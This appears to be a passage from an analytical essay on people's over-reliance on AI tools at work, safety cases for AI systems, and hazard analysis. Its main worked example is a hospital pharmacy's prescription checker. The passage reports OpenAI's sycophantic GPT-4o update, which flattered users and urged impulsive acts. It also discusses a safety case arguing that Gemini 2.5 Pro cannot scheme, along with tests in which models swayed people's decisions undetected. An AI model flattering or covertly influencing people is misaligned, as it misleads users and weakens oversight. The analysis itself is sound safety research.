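The feedback loop at the invented clinic also depends on workload. The closest measurement comes from the University of Montreal Hospital Center and covers single working days. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* reports on 1,700 colonoscopies, grouped by their place in the doctor's schedule. With AI, doctors found adenomas in 49.9% of their first three procedures of the day and 39.9% of later ones. Without AI, the rate stayed near 40% all day, which makes it less likely that the later patients were different. The researchers suspected that doctors tire of the alerts. Later in the day, doctors using AI lost its benefit but did no worse than colleagues working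 without it, so the effect is milder than the one at the invented clinic.

Few studies cover the clinic's situation, in which AI drafts a document and a professional checks and signs it. Strong and colleagues reviewed 140 studies from 2015 to October 2025, and only 11 dealt with administrative work and documentation of this kind. Four of the 11 compared the quality of the output with a known correct answer, and three measured time objectively. Most of the other research concerns diagnosis, usually over short tasks. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) looked at 25 reviews of what happens to clinical AI after development and found that there was still little mature evidence from systems in routine care.

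People can also use a tool for a long time without learning how far to trust it. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Sánchez explains that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, which makes such a pattern hard to notice. This fault was in the model from the start and did not come from a change in how people used it.

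Ibrahim and colleagues describe incidents and warnings from law and programming, but these don't measure how people's checking of AI output changes. Lawyers filed a court brief citing six cases that a language model had invented, and developers who don't verify AI-written code may release applications with serious security holes. Ibrahim and colleagues also had three language models classify 1,339 AI incidents reported from 2015 to 2025. Incidents involving over-reliance became more numerous as more people used AI, but their share of all incidents stayed fairly steady. More users would produce more incidents even if each of them checked as carefully as before. An incident database also leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed, which are the ones a lapse in checking produces.

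The body that handles negligence claims for the National Health Service in England has also received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor, according to a September 2026 opinion article cited by Sánchez. Such claims may eventually reveal something about working habits, but there are too few to estimate a rate.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real practice that looked for doctors copying from a chatbot called PreA and found none. The trial compared notes that doctors wrote with and without PreA's help. A statistical classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart, and the notes showed no significant difference in history-taking, diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans. If the doctors had been pasting in PreA's assessments wholesale, the notes should have looked different. The trial provides less evidence about how closely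 the doctors read PreA's output, or whether they would still write their own notes a year later.

### Where AI helps, and where people trust it too little

People often do better with AI, and the evidence for this is stronger than the evidence of harm. In Sweden, the MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to standard reading by two radiologists. Sánchez reports that the AI-supported readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and had 44% less reading work. They didn't miss more cancers, as 1.55 women per 1,000 had a cancer appear between screening rounds, against 1.76 in the standard group. In colonoscopy, a meta-analysis of 28 randomised trials with 23,861 participants, cited in *Colorectal Cancer*, found a 20% relative rise in the adenoma detection rate with AI. Strong and colleagues counted positive results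 in 121 of their 140 studies, but they warn against treating that as an estimate of how well AI works, because the studies measured such different things.

These benefits are compatible with automation bias. A tool that is nearly always right can improve average performance even if its users accept the few errors it makes. Trials are also better at detecting benefit than harm, as Sánchez points out, because researchers usually choose the number of participants to detect a benefit. A serious error that a tired reader misses may be too rare for a trial to detect.

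Sánchez suggests that the type of output affects how easily people can tell when to accept it. A box drawn around a spot on a scan takes a second to check, but checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes about as much thought as working it out. No trial has tested this idea directly. If it is right, the clinic's letters fall somewhere in between, because a doctor can quickly compare a dose with the notes but has to go through the case again to judge whether the letter left out something important.

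People can also fail to use good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether access to GPT-4 improved doctors' diagnoses. By Sánchez's account, 50 doctors took part, and those with access scored a median of 76% on complex written cases, against 74% for those without. GPT-4 working alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including poor prompting and a tendency to dismiss correct suggestions that contradicted the doctor's first impression, but they didn't test these explanations. The trial was small, with only six cases, and newer models have long since surpassed the one it used. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' performance.

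Distrust of this kind is called algorithm aversion. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that roughly 75% of studies on the topic have found it, most strongly among highly trained experts. The same doctor could easily show both algorithm aversion and automation bias, rejecting a correct suggestion that conflicts with a first hunch and accepting a wrong one that agrees with it. A deployer that responds to automation bias by telling staff to be more sceptical may therefore prevent some errors and cause others. As models improve, overruling them without good reason will do patients more harm.

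### ChatGPT's flattering update

One example from outside workplaces is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this raised safety concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance, and began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

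OpenAI's standard test results had looked good before the release, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. But the company had no test that specifically tracked sycophancy, and it released the new version.

Part of the problem was that OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users to train its models. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Someone can enjoy every flattering answer and still be worse off after a month of them, and this harm can't be detected from ratings given right after each answer.

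In the post-mortem, OpenAI also said that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. This use had not been a primary focus of its safety work, and the company promised to give it more attention. At the time, OpenAI had 500 million weekly users.

The flattery was present as soon as OpenAI released the update, so it did not emerge from use. But users had gradually, of their own accord, begun to seek more personal advice, which made the flattery more dangerous. Encouraging someone to quit their job in a rage may do much more damage than praising a weak poem. OpenAI had tested the new model against an outdated picture of its users. It caught the problem within days because the flattery was blatant and people complained. Three days is too short to show whether anyone became dependent, so the episode is better evidence of the limits of OpenAI's testing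 than of how sycophancy affects people.

### How experts rank over-reliance

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) reports a late-2025 survey in which 272 experts compared 24 risks from AI. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings and reasons over several rounds, read one another's reasons, and may revise their answers. "Overreliance & unsafe use" ranked eighth when every expert picked the three risks that most concerned them, and 20th when experts rated the severity of the risks they knew about.

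Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may weigh risks outside their own field differently, or that the severity scale leaves out something the experts care about. The top of that scale was more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to society. Thousands of separate mistakes in clinics and offices don't look like that, even if they add up to a great deal of harm. Still, the experts gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and companies took pragmatic precautions. These figures are expert opinion and can't replace the missing studies of people at work.

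The experts considered health care highly vulnerable to over-reliance. For nearly all the risks, they judged users and the affected public the most exposed, but gave them at most moderate responsibility for addressing them. They assigned most of the responsibility to governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose models, although a developer may never find out that doctors at a clinic have stopped reading the letters.

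## Whether a safety argument can state these risks

A safety case can include the possibility that staff will stop checking a tool's output, because the claims and assumptions in a safety case are ordinary sentences, which can describe people as well as equipment. But published safety cases for AI mostly leave out the people who use the system. Some authors exclude users from the scope, and others assume that human oversight will work without giving evidence for it.

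### A pharmacist and a prescription checker

Suppose a hospital buys an AI tool that reads each new prescription and flags the ones that look dangerous, such as a tenfold overdose. A pharmacist still reviews every prescription, flagged or not, before the pharmacy releases the drug. The hospital's safety case might contain this argument:

- *Top claim:* For as long as the hospital uses the tool, no more than 10% of dangerous prescriptions get past both the tool and the pharmacist.
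- *Claim 1:* The tool flags at least 60% of dangerous prescriptions.
- *Claim 2:* Pharmacists stop every dangerous prescription that the tool flags.
- *Claim 3:* Pharmacists check unflagged prescriptions independently of the tool, and catch at least 75% of the dangerous ones.
- *Context:* The weekday dispensary has three pharmacists on duty. Each reviews at most 30 prescriptions an hour, which allows two minutes for each.
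- *Assumptions:* The hospital will add staff if the number of prescriptions rises. Pharmacists can open the patient's full record.
- *Defeater A:* After months in which nearly all unflagged prescriptions were fine, pharmacists only skim them.
- *Defeater B:* The tool misses the same errors that pharmacists find difficult, such as a clash with a drug that appears only in a free-text note.

A defeater is a recorded reason why a claim or a step in the argument might be false. Safety specialists also use defeaters to counter an author's bias, but here they only record the risk. Defeater A describes an emergent risk from use because it depends on months of good experience with the tool, which nobody has on the first morning. Defeater B does not, because it could already be true that morning.

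Claim 3 is the hardest to support. It requires pharmacists to catch at least 75% of dangerous prescriptions when working with the tool, but the easiest evidence to collect is a test of pharmacists working without it. Even if they caught 80% in that test, the result wouldn't show that they would catch 75% when using the tool.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) call this kind of step "substitution" in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. Their example replaces a claim about how well an AI system finds security holes in software with a claim about its score on a set of test tasks. The step works only if the tasks and test conditions resemble the real world, so they add this requirement to the diagram as a "side-claim", which needs support like any other claim. The pharmacy's side-claim would be that pharmacists check unflagged prescriptions as well as they checked all prescriptions before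 they had the tool. If the safety case includes that claim, a reviewer can ask how the hospital knows it is true. Otherwise, reviewers will probably accept the 80% as evidence for Claim 3.

### How much the second check is worth

The percentages for the pharmacy are illustrative, but they show how much depends on the side-claim. The basic calculation comes from *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026), which argues against judging an AI system by its accuracy alone. Radpour was responding to researchers who had tested models' knowledge of laboratory safety and concluded that current models were unsafe to deploy because none passed 70% at identifying hazards. Radpour replies that a laboratory also has people in it, and an accident happens only if both the person and the AI miss the same hazard.

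On this view, even a weak tool can help a lot. The pharmacist alone misses 20% of dangerous prescriptions and the tool alone misses 40%. If their mistakes are independent, together they miss 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%, less than half of what the pharmacist misses alone.

Independence here means the pharmacist catches 80% of the errors the tool missed, the same rate as for all errors. To drop that assumption, let *h* be the pharmacist's catch rate on the errors the tool missed. If pharmacists act on every correct flag, the share of errors that gets past both is 0.4 × (1 − *h*).

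| Pharmacist's catch rate on errors the tool missed (*h*) | Dangerous prescriptions that get past both | Compared with no tool (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (independent mistakes) | 8% | better |
| 75% (the minimum in Claim 3) | 10% | better |
| 50% | 20% | no better |
| 30% | 28% | worse |

The tool is the same in every row, and so is its score on any test the developer could run without a pharmacist present.

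There are two reasons to doubt that *h* would be 80%. One is Defeater B: some errors are hard for everybody to catch. Suppose half of the dangerous prescriptions are easy to spot and half are hard. The pharmacist catches 95% of the easy ones and 65% of the hard ones, which averages 80%. The tool catches 90% and 30%, which averages 60%. Even if their mistakes are independent within each group, 12.5% of dangerous prescriptions now get past both, and *h* is about 69%. The top claim is therefore false from the first day, even if pharmacists check as carefully as they did before.

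The other reason is Defeater A. Radpour argues that the two kinds of mistakes have different causes, since a language model doesn't get tired, develop tunnel vision in an emergency or become used to bending the rules. That is a fair point about the model's mistakes, but the pharmacist's attention can depend on what the tool does. Radpour accepts that the most dangerous situation is when people defer uncritically to wrong output, and that the benefit depends on how people respond to the tool. The paper still treats the mistakes as largely uncorrelated when the AI only advises or audits, and has no measurements of *h* to support this.

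The small breast-screening experiment in the previous section came close to measuring *h*. When readers had the AI's prompts, they found far fewer of the cancers that the AI missed than when they worked alone. The experiment's figures don't belong in the formula for a pharmacy, but they are a good reason not to assume independence.

The hospital may still be better off with the tool. Radpour also considers a person on a night shift who catches only half of all hazards, helped by a tool that catches 70%. If their mistakes are independent, 15% of hazards get past both. A tired person may be especially tempted to trust the tool, so suppose *h* falls to 20%. Then 24% get past both, which is still less than half of the 50% the person would miss alone. If a tool catches more hazards than the person would alone, and the person acts on its flags, the two together will catch more than the person alone,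 even if the person checks nothing else. The risk of doing worse with a tool is greatest when it is weaker than the person but good enough for the person to relax.

Claim 2 could also fail. If pharmacists wrongly dismiss one in ten correct flags, another 6% of dangerous prescriptions get through, raising the best-case figure from 8% to 14%. In a pharmacy with two minutes per prescription, false alarms use up checking time, and people may learn to dismiss the flags, though Radpour treats false alarms as a minor problem compared with the catastrophe of a missed hazard.

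One weakness of the notation is that it branches downwards, with separate evidence under each claim, even though these claims affect one another. Suppose the developer improves the tool so that it catches 70% of errors. Claim 1 now has stronger support, and with *h* at 80%, the share of errors that gets past both the tool and the pharmacists would fall to 6%. But if pharmacists notice the improvement and relax until *h* is 50%, the share rises to 15%. An engineer who updates only the evidence for Claim 1 would record an improvement while the pharmacy became less safe. A careful author can add a side-claim that better performance by the tool won't reduce checking, but nothing in the diagram prompts them to.

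### Cases about models and cases about whole systems

The hospital's argument covers a whole system of a tool, some pharmacists and a dispensary, whereas most safety cases for frontier AI cover a model. Buhl and colleagues list scope, objectives, arguments and evidence as the four components of a safety case. The choice of scope often determines whether a safety case can include users at all.

The template by Goemans and colleagues, for example, helps a developer argue that a model can't make cyberattacks much more dangerous. The developer first lists the simplest ways the model might help an attacker, specifying the type of attacker, the method and the target for each. The developer then turns these into hacking exercises and tests whether the model could help an attacker perform at the next skill level. If the model fails to provide the easiest kinds of help, the developer can argue that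 it would also fail to provide the harder ones.

The claim at the top of the diagram is about the overall safety of the system, and it is the one a hospital would care about. Goemans and colleagues mark it as out of scope. They say that a real safety case should describe the deployment context in more detail, such as whether the developer releases the model in stages and whether people can download it. Those details determine who can access the model, but not how a pharmacist will work with it after six months.

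The template does ask for evidence that the developer monitors the model's use and the wider threat landscape, and for a procedure to revise the case when circumstances change. But the monitoring is meant to detect new kinds of cyberattack, so a developer could follow the whole procedure correctly and never learn that the pharmacists had begun to skim.

Goemans and colleagues present the template as a proof of concept, so a narrow scope is appropriate. The UK's AI Security Institute, whose researchers helped to write the template, acknowledges in *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* that a full safety case for a current system would also need sociotechnical arguments, which cover people and organisations as well as technology. The institute's examples are arguments that the organisation has an appropriate safety culture and that the relevant staff have the right knowledge and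 training.

Those examples are a start, but they wouldn't establish Claim 3, which is about what a pharmacist does with the four-hundredth unflagged prescription of the week. A training certificate is only evidence of what the pharmacist has learned. The doctors in the Pakistani trial were trained too, and they still missed some of the planted errors. A sociotechnical argument needs evidence of behaviour, preferably from people doing the job under the usual time pressure.

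In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) of the University of York object more broadly that frontier safety cases mostly justify a release by showing that a finished model did nothing dangerous in tests. They compare this with aerospace, where engineers count an aircraft as safe because of decisions made throughout its development, not just because it didn't crash in tests. They also criticise an AI Security Institute paper for implying that arguments about organisational and training culture matter only for less capable systems. They think a more capable and more opaque system probably needs a safe organisation around it even more.

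Yet their worked example leaves the pharmacist out too. Its top goal is that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact, and it addresses two hazards under that goal, a model that deceives its developers and a model that helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The example covers development, deployment and the period afterwards, but it still omits ordinary users because its top goal concerns only catastrophes. Patients could die if a dispensary lets through 28% of dangerous prescriptions, but the harm would fall far short of a catastrophe.

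Model-only cases have a good defence. Habli and colleagues distinguish "upstream" safety, which concerns a model before anyone has chosen a use for it, from "downstream" safety in a particular setting. They accept that some abilities, such as hiding behaviour during tests, are worrying wherever people use the model, and that the developer is the right party to look for them. A developer also can't know the details of each setting, such as how many pharmacists a hospital will have on duty next winter. Habli and colleagues suggest that developers should show with high confidence that a model lacks such worrying behaviours, without calling it "safe", and that someone should assess the safety risk as soon as the setting is known. This division of labour is sensible, provided that a hospital buying a model with a good upstream case doesn't assume that the downstream work has been done.

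### Oversight as an assumption

A safety case can also include people and still leave out how they adapt, by assuming that their oversight works. For example, Google DeepMind's published safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model argues that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. One step starts from the claim that human employees under the company's ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. To cause such harm under similar oversight, a scheming AI would therefore need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans, and the tests suggest that this model is not.

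That step works only if people watch the AI at least as effectively as they watch one another. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They found that the safety case covers "internal deployment" but doesn't specify which teams will use the model, for what purpose or under whose oversight. It is unclear whether "internal" includes all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The case describes oversight only in the abstract, without specifying the reviewers' roles, who can approve the model's actions or how quickly anyone could intervene.

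DeepMind's diagram lists "threat modelling and examples" as the evidence that ordinary oversight is enough. The reviewers found a short paragraph of this evidence, based on the claim that oversight has worked in the past against all but the most skilled employees. They give counterexamples that required no stealth. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a faulty software change passed its ordinary controls, and in 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers.

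Barrett and colleagues also doubt that oversight would stay as good as it was at first. They expect people to scrutinise the AI less as they come to trust it, managers to relax permissions to speed up work, and the AI to produce more than reviewers can read. In DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time. If AI systems also help to write the software that monitors AI, oversight will partly depend on the systems it is supposed to check.

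DeepMind had recorded some of these problems itself. Its list of defeaters includes the possibilities that people will trust AI more than they trust human colleagues and that companies will oversee it less closely to save money. DeepMind therefore stated a risk from how people adapt, in roughly the form of the pharmacy's Defeater A, but left it unresolved and kept the conclusion. The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had written it only as research, where unresolved defeaters are more acceptable. They claim only that the argument doesn't yet rule out severe harm, not that such harm will occur.

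The equivalent shortcut at the hospital would be to delete Claim 3 and add "a pharmacist reviews every prescription" to the assumptions. That could arguably be true even if the pharmacist only glanced at each prescription for five seconds. Every safety case has to make some assumptions, and it is reasonable to assume that the hospital will still have electricity. But the pharmacist's catch rate can move the result from 8% to 28%, and there are practical ways to measure it. An author should treat anything that important and measurable as a claim and supply the evidence.

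To test Claim 3, the hospital could slip invented dangerous prescriptions that the tool doesn't flag into the ordinary queue, with a safeguard to stop any drug from being dispensed. The pharmacists would need to be working with the tool at normal speed. The test would have to be fairly large. If the true catch rate is 80%, a test with 50 planted errors has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. That is enough to distinguish 80% from 50%, but distinguishing 80% from the required 75% would take about 250 planted errors. One round would support the claim only for the period in which it took place, so the hospital would have to measure *h* again later to support the words "for as long as the hospital uses the tool".

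### York's BIG argument

Habli and colleagues propose connecting the upstream and downstream parts of a safety case through the BIG argument ("balanced, integrated and grounded"), which they draw in GSN as a set of linked modules. The top module is an ethical argument that the benefits, the remaining risks and any limits on people's autonomy are distributed fairly among everyone affected. One or more system arguments support it, each about an AI system in its physical and organisational setting. Arguments about the models support the system arguments, with separate modules for single-purpose and general-purpose models.

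Their example of a treatment tool for sepsis shows how the levels connect. The tool recommends doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, and a sudden change of dose can seriously harm the patient. Researchers found that the model recommended a large change between consecutive doses in 35% of cases, whereas clinicians had made one in 3%. They retrained the model with a penalty for large changes and gave it information about how the dose was changing. The retrained model recommended a large change in 8% of cases. The safety argument records the link between the danger to patients and the resulting requirement on the model.

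The same connection could help the pharmacist. In the example with easy and hard errors, the tool caught 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, and 12.5% of all errors got past both the tool and the pharmacists. A tool that caught 30% of the easy errors and 90% of the hard ones would have the same 60% average, but only 3.5% of errors would get past both if the pharmacists kept checking as before. A developer who sees only the average can't tell these tools apart, but a hospital that knows which errors its pharmacists miss could ask for the second one.

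User adaptation would belong mainly in the system argument. Habli and colleagues include over-reliance and under-reliance there, along with staffing levels that affect whether people can support the AI's work. The system argument's top claim covers the system's "entire operational life", and Claim 3 and Defeater A would fit easily within it. User adaptation also belongs partly in the ethical argument, where respect for human autonomy is a condition of effective oversight. If pharmacists have to justify every disagreement with the tool to a manager, they may stop disagreeing, and their review then protects patients less than is assumed in the system argument.

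An example from intensive care shows most clearly the kind of evidence this would take. Researchers mapped how nurses actually give drugs through a drip. Under the official procedure, a nurse should have a written prescription first. In an emergency, or when the doctor is too busy to write one, the nurse may start the drug on the doctor's spoken instruction and receive the prescription afterwards. A designer who had read only the procedure would not know this, and an AI system that required an electronic prescription first would take away a flexibility that patients sometimes need.

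But the researchers made this map to understand existing practice before anyone automated part of it, so it can't show how nurses will work around the AI a year after it arrives. To support a claim about adaptation, someone would have to repeat the study once the tool had become routine and compare the two maps. Habli and colleagues want safety cases to change with evidence from actual operation, but their paper concentrates on the structure of the argument, and none of its examples follows users after deployment. They call for case studies of real AI systems, and one that did follow users would be especially useful.

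### CSIRO's templates and a changing context

A second approach is to build safety cases from reusable templates. In *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies for CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and sorted the claims, arguments and evidence they found into types. They turned these types into templates that a team with little experience of safety cases could fill in.

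Several of the types would suit the pharmacy. A "constrained" claim holds only under stated conditions, and one example limits a system to text from internal sources and use by authorised employees. The hospital could claim that the tool is safe while each pharmacist reviews no more than 30 prescriptions an hour. A "barrier" argument describes several independent safeguards, so that human review can catch what an automated filter misses. The pharmacist has this role, and the argument has the same weakness, because it depends on the barriers being independent. The evidence types include user studies that test whether human oversight is effective, which is the sort of evidence Claim 3 needs.

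An "envelope-constrained" claim goes further. It holds only while the system stays within tested limits, and the system has to move to a safe state when it leaves them. The hospital could include *h* in the envelope, with 75% as the lower limit. Lee and colleagues suggest handing over to a human as one safe response. That helps when the software is failing, but here *h* would fall below 75% because the human check had failed. The hospital would need a different response, such as giving each pharmacist fewer prescriptions or having a second pharmacist check high-risk drugs.

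Lee and colleagues provide a "continuous-evolution" pattern for systems that change after deployment. Its top claim is that an AI system "remains acceptably safe after update U". To support this claim, the developer or deployer shows that it controlled the update properly, that the new version performs no worse than the old one, and that a set of safety measurements remains within limits agreed in advance. The changes Lee and colleagues list are new models, retraining, fresh data, changes to the surrounding software and connections to new tools.

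All of these are changes to the technology. When pharmacists gradually begin to skim, there is no update U and so no new version to compare with the old one. The running measurements could still reveal the problem, but only if someone had chosen one that depends on how pharmacists behave. The hospital could easily extend the pattern by counting a staffing cut, a higher hourly target or the tool's first use on a new ward as an "update" that requires fresh evidence. Slow changes in habit would need scheduled reviews instead, since no single event would trigger one.

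Lee and colleagues' main case study shows how the choice of measurement can go wrong. Government agencies often have two people score each contract bid independently and then settle their differences. A pilot system replaced one of these people with an AI model. Nobody knows the "correct" score for a bid, so the safety case claims only that the new arrangement is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one. On 200 synthetic bids, human pairs were inconsistent 3.0% of the time and human-AI pairs 2.8% of the time. The agreed limit was 5%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the agency can safely adopt the AI review and recommend continuous monitoring of agreement and fairness.

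Agreement is a reasonable measure as long as the two reviewers work separately. But Lee and colleagues say the AI would also give the remaining human structured assessments and justifications. If the human reads these before scoring, the two scores are no longer independent, and over-reliance on the AI will increase agreement. A reviewer who copied every score from the AI would reduce the inconsistency rate to zero, which is within the limit, even though the agency would in effect have gone from two reviewers to one.

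A safety case for this system would need a claim that the human still forms a separate judgement. The agency could support this claim by having the human submit a score before seeing the AI's, and by checking whether human reviewers notice serious faults in bids that the AI has scored highly. Both measures would also guard against the opposite problem, in which a reviewer distrusts the AI so much that they ignore its good advice.

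## Whether hazard analysis can find these risks in advance

The pharmacy's safety case could list skimming as a defeater only because somebody had thought of it. A sceptic might conclude that safety cases can do little about risks of this kind, and argue as follows:

1. A safety case covers only hazards that its authors have identified.
2. Hazards that come from people adapting to a tool appear only after deployment.
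3. Therefore, a safety case written before deployment cannot cover them.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but both premises claim too much.

### Foreseeable kinds and unforeseeable forms

Hazards from adaptation arise only after deployment, since nobody skims on the first morning, but analysts can identify the main kinds earlier because they are well known. When Ibrahim and colleagues had language models pick out incidents of over-reliance, the signs they told the models to look for included people accepting output without verifying it, people no longer paying attention because they trust the automation, and an AI deciding alone when the decision needed human judgement. Before the pharmacy installs the tool, an analyst could use that list to work out how staff might come to over-rely on it.

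Future users can often identify the risks too. In *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data* (2026), health professionals considered an AI aid for interpreting data that patients collect about themselves. They identified over-reliance and declining analytical skills as risks, and one mentioned laziness.

Accident investigators also expect companies to foresee complacency. In March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed a pedestrian while the operator in the car was looking at a phone. As Dobbe recounts, the US National Transportation Safety Board put the operator's behaviour first among the causes, but it also faulted Uber for inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of its operators and a lack of measures against their complacency.

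An analyst can sometimes predict how people's use of a system will create a risk. Airliners carry a system called TCAS, which tells pilots how to manoeuvre to avoid a collision. Pilots can suppress these instructions to avoid being distracted at critical moments. Leveson and Thomas (2018) point out in *STPA Handbook*, a manual of hazard analysis, that this option creates a new hazard, because a pilot might use it at other times. The specification for TCAS therefore records the assumption that pilots will suppress the instructions only during take-off or on final approach to parallel runways, and airlines can check whether that is true.

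Other ways of using a tool would surprise any analyst. For example, pharmacists might discover that entering a prescription twice makes an annoying flag disappear. And even when analysts expect pharmacists to skim prescriptions, they can't know in advance whether pharmacists will catch 70% or 30% of the errors the tool misses.

A safety case can cover more than identified hazards, because a hospital can also claim that it will detect *unidentified* hazards before they do much harm. To support that claim, it needs a measurement that works whatever the cause of the harm. For example, a second pharmacist could recheck a random sample of 200 prescriptions each week without seeing the first pharmacist's decisions.

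This may be slow. Suppose one prescription in 100 is dangerous. If 8% of the dangerous ones get past both the tool and the first pharmacist, the recheck will find one about every six weeks. If that share rises to 28%, the recheck will find one about every two weeks. The hospital would need months to be confident that anything had changed, and patients would be taking the drugs in the meantime. Planting errors in the queue would reveal the decline much faster, but a hospital would do that only if it had already identified skimming as a risk. A claim to detect unexpected problems is therefore most convincing where mistakes are frequent, visible and easy to reverse.

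A safety case written before deployment can name the main ways people adapt to AI and provide a way to notice others, but it will miss some specific ones and can't show how strong the effects will be. How much it misses depends on how well the people writing it search for hazards. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that frontier AI companies' safety frameworks mention workshops with experts, internal discussions and forecasts, but no systematic method for identifying hazards.

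### How failure-based methods treat people

Engineers have several methods for finding hazards in advance. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), they list the parts of a system, ask how each could fail, and trace the consequences. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which comes from the chemical industry, a team uses prompts such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" to look for ways the system could deviate from what its designers intended. For example, applying "more" to the flow in a pipe might reveal that a tank could burst.

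Both methods can include people. An FMEA of the pharmacy might have a row in which the pharmacist fails to notice an overdose, with fatigue as the cause, the patient's death as a possible effect, and training as the remedy. A HAZOP team might consider "no check" and "late check". But each entry treats the pharmacist as a part that sometimes fails, and nothing in the table prompts the analyst to ask whether the tool's success is making those failures more common.

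Leveson and Thomas trace this weakness to the assumptions behind splitting a system into parts. The method works if each part behaves the same alone as in the whole system, and if there are no feedback loops. Neither condition holds when a pharmacist uses a good tool. The estimate that only 8% of dangerous prescriptions would get past both the tool and the pharmacist relied on the same assumptions.

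A flight simulator at the University of Graz shows how looking at one part can lead to the wrong remedy. Its rudder pedals kept breaking, although identical pedals in the real aircraft did not. A real aircraft's nose dips slightly as it comes to a stop, but the simulator didn't reproduce this. Without that cue, pilots braked harder and for longer. The best remedy was to change the software, but someone who looked only at the parts might have blamed the pilots, retrained them or bought stronger pedals.

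Analysts can use the older methods to examine human behaviour. The safety analysts for TCAS used a fault tree, which works backwards from an accident through the combinations of events that could cause it. They included detailed human behaviour because they didn't limit the tree to events whose probability they could calculate. Leveson calls it the most complete fault tree she had seen in 35 years, though she says STPA would have found many more scenarios.

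*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) applies failure modes to each exchange between a person and an AI system instead of to each part of the system. For every exchange, the analyst asks how the machine's output could be wrong and whether the person will use it as the designer intended, misuse it, abuse it or stop using it. In the paper's invented example, an AI system recommends landing sequences that an air traffic controller can't understand in time. If this keeps happening, the controller may ignore the system altogether or follow it without understanding.

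That is a form of adaptation, and a failure-based method found it. However, their analysis traces the change to bad output, whereas the pharmacists begin to skim because the output is good. The question about how people will use the output could still help an analyst identify the skimming, but only if the analyst asks it about a tool that is working well. Larwood and colleagues don't claim their questions are exhaustive, and they leave others to develop a question about change over time.

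### STPA in the pharmacy

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a four-step method that treats safety as a problem of control. People and machines control one another's behaviour, and inadequate control can lead to an accident even if no component has failed.

The analyst first identifies the *losses* that the people involved want to prevent, which at the pharmacy are mainly the injury or death of a patient. The analyst then lists the *hazards*, which STPA defines as states of the whole system that will lead to a loss in the worst circumstances. One hazard (H1) is that the pharmacy releases a dangerous prescription. Another (H2) is that it delays a drug that a patient urgently needs. Without H2, the analyst might recommend spending ten minutes on every prescription. The analyst leaves "the pharmacist is distracted" off the list because it is a possible cause of H1, and naming causes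 this early tends to narrow the search.

The second step is to draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who directs whom and what feedback they get. Hospital managers set staffing levels and the hourly target. Pharmacists release or stop prescriptions. For feedback, pharmacists see the tool's flags and the patient's record, while managers see how many prescriptions each pharmacist clears and how many incidents staff report. The diagram already shows a gap, because nobody learns how many dangerous prescriptions the pharmacists miss.

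In the third step, the analyst takes each action in the diagram and looks for circumstances that would make it unsafe. There are four possibilities: someone doesn't take the action when it is needed, takes it when it is harmful, takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it for too long or too short a time. Two of the resulting *unsafe control actions* might be:

- *Managers and the target:* Managers raise the target above 30 prescriptions an hour while pharmacists still have to check every unflagged prescription themselves (H1).
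- *Pharmacists and the queue:* A pharmacist releases a dangerous unflagged prescription before checking the patient's record, when more prescriptions are waiting than the staff can check at two minutes each (H1).

A manager who raises a target hasn't failed in any ordinary sense, so an FMEA could easily omit this action. STPA also considers the worst case, so the analyst must keep the pharmacist's action on the list even though a nurse might catch the mistake.

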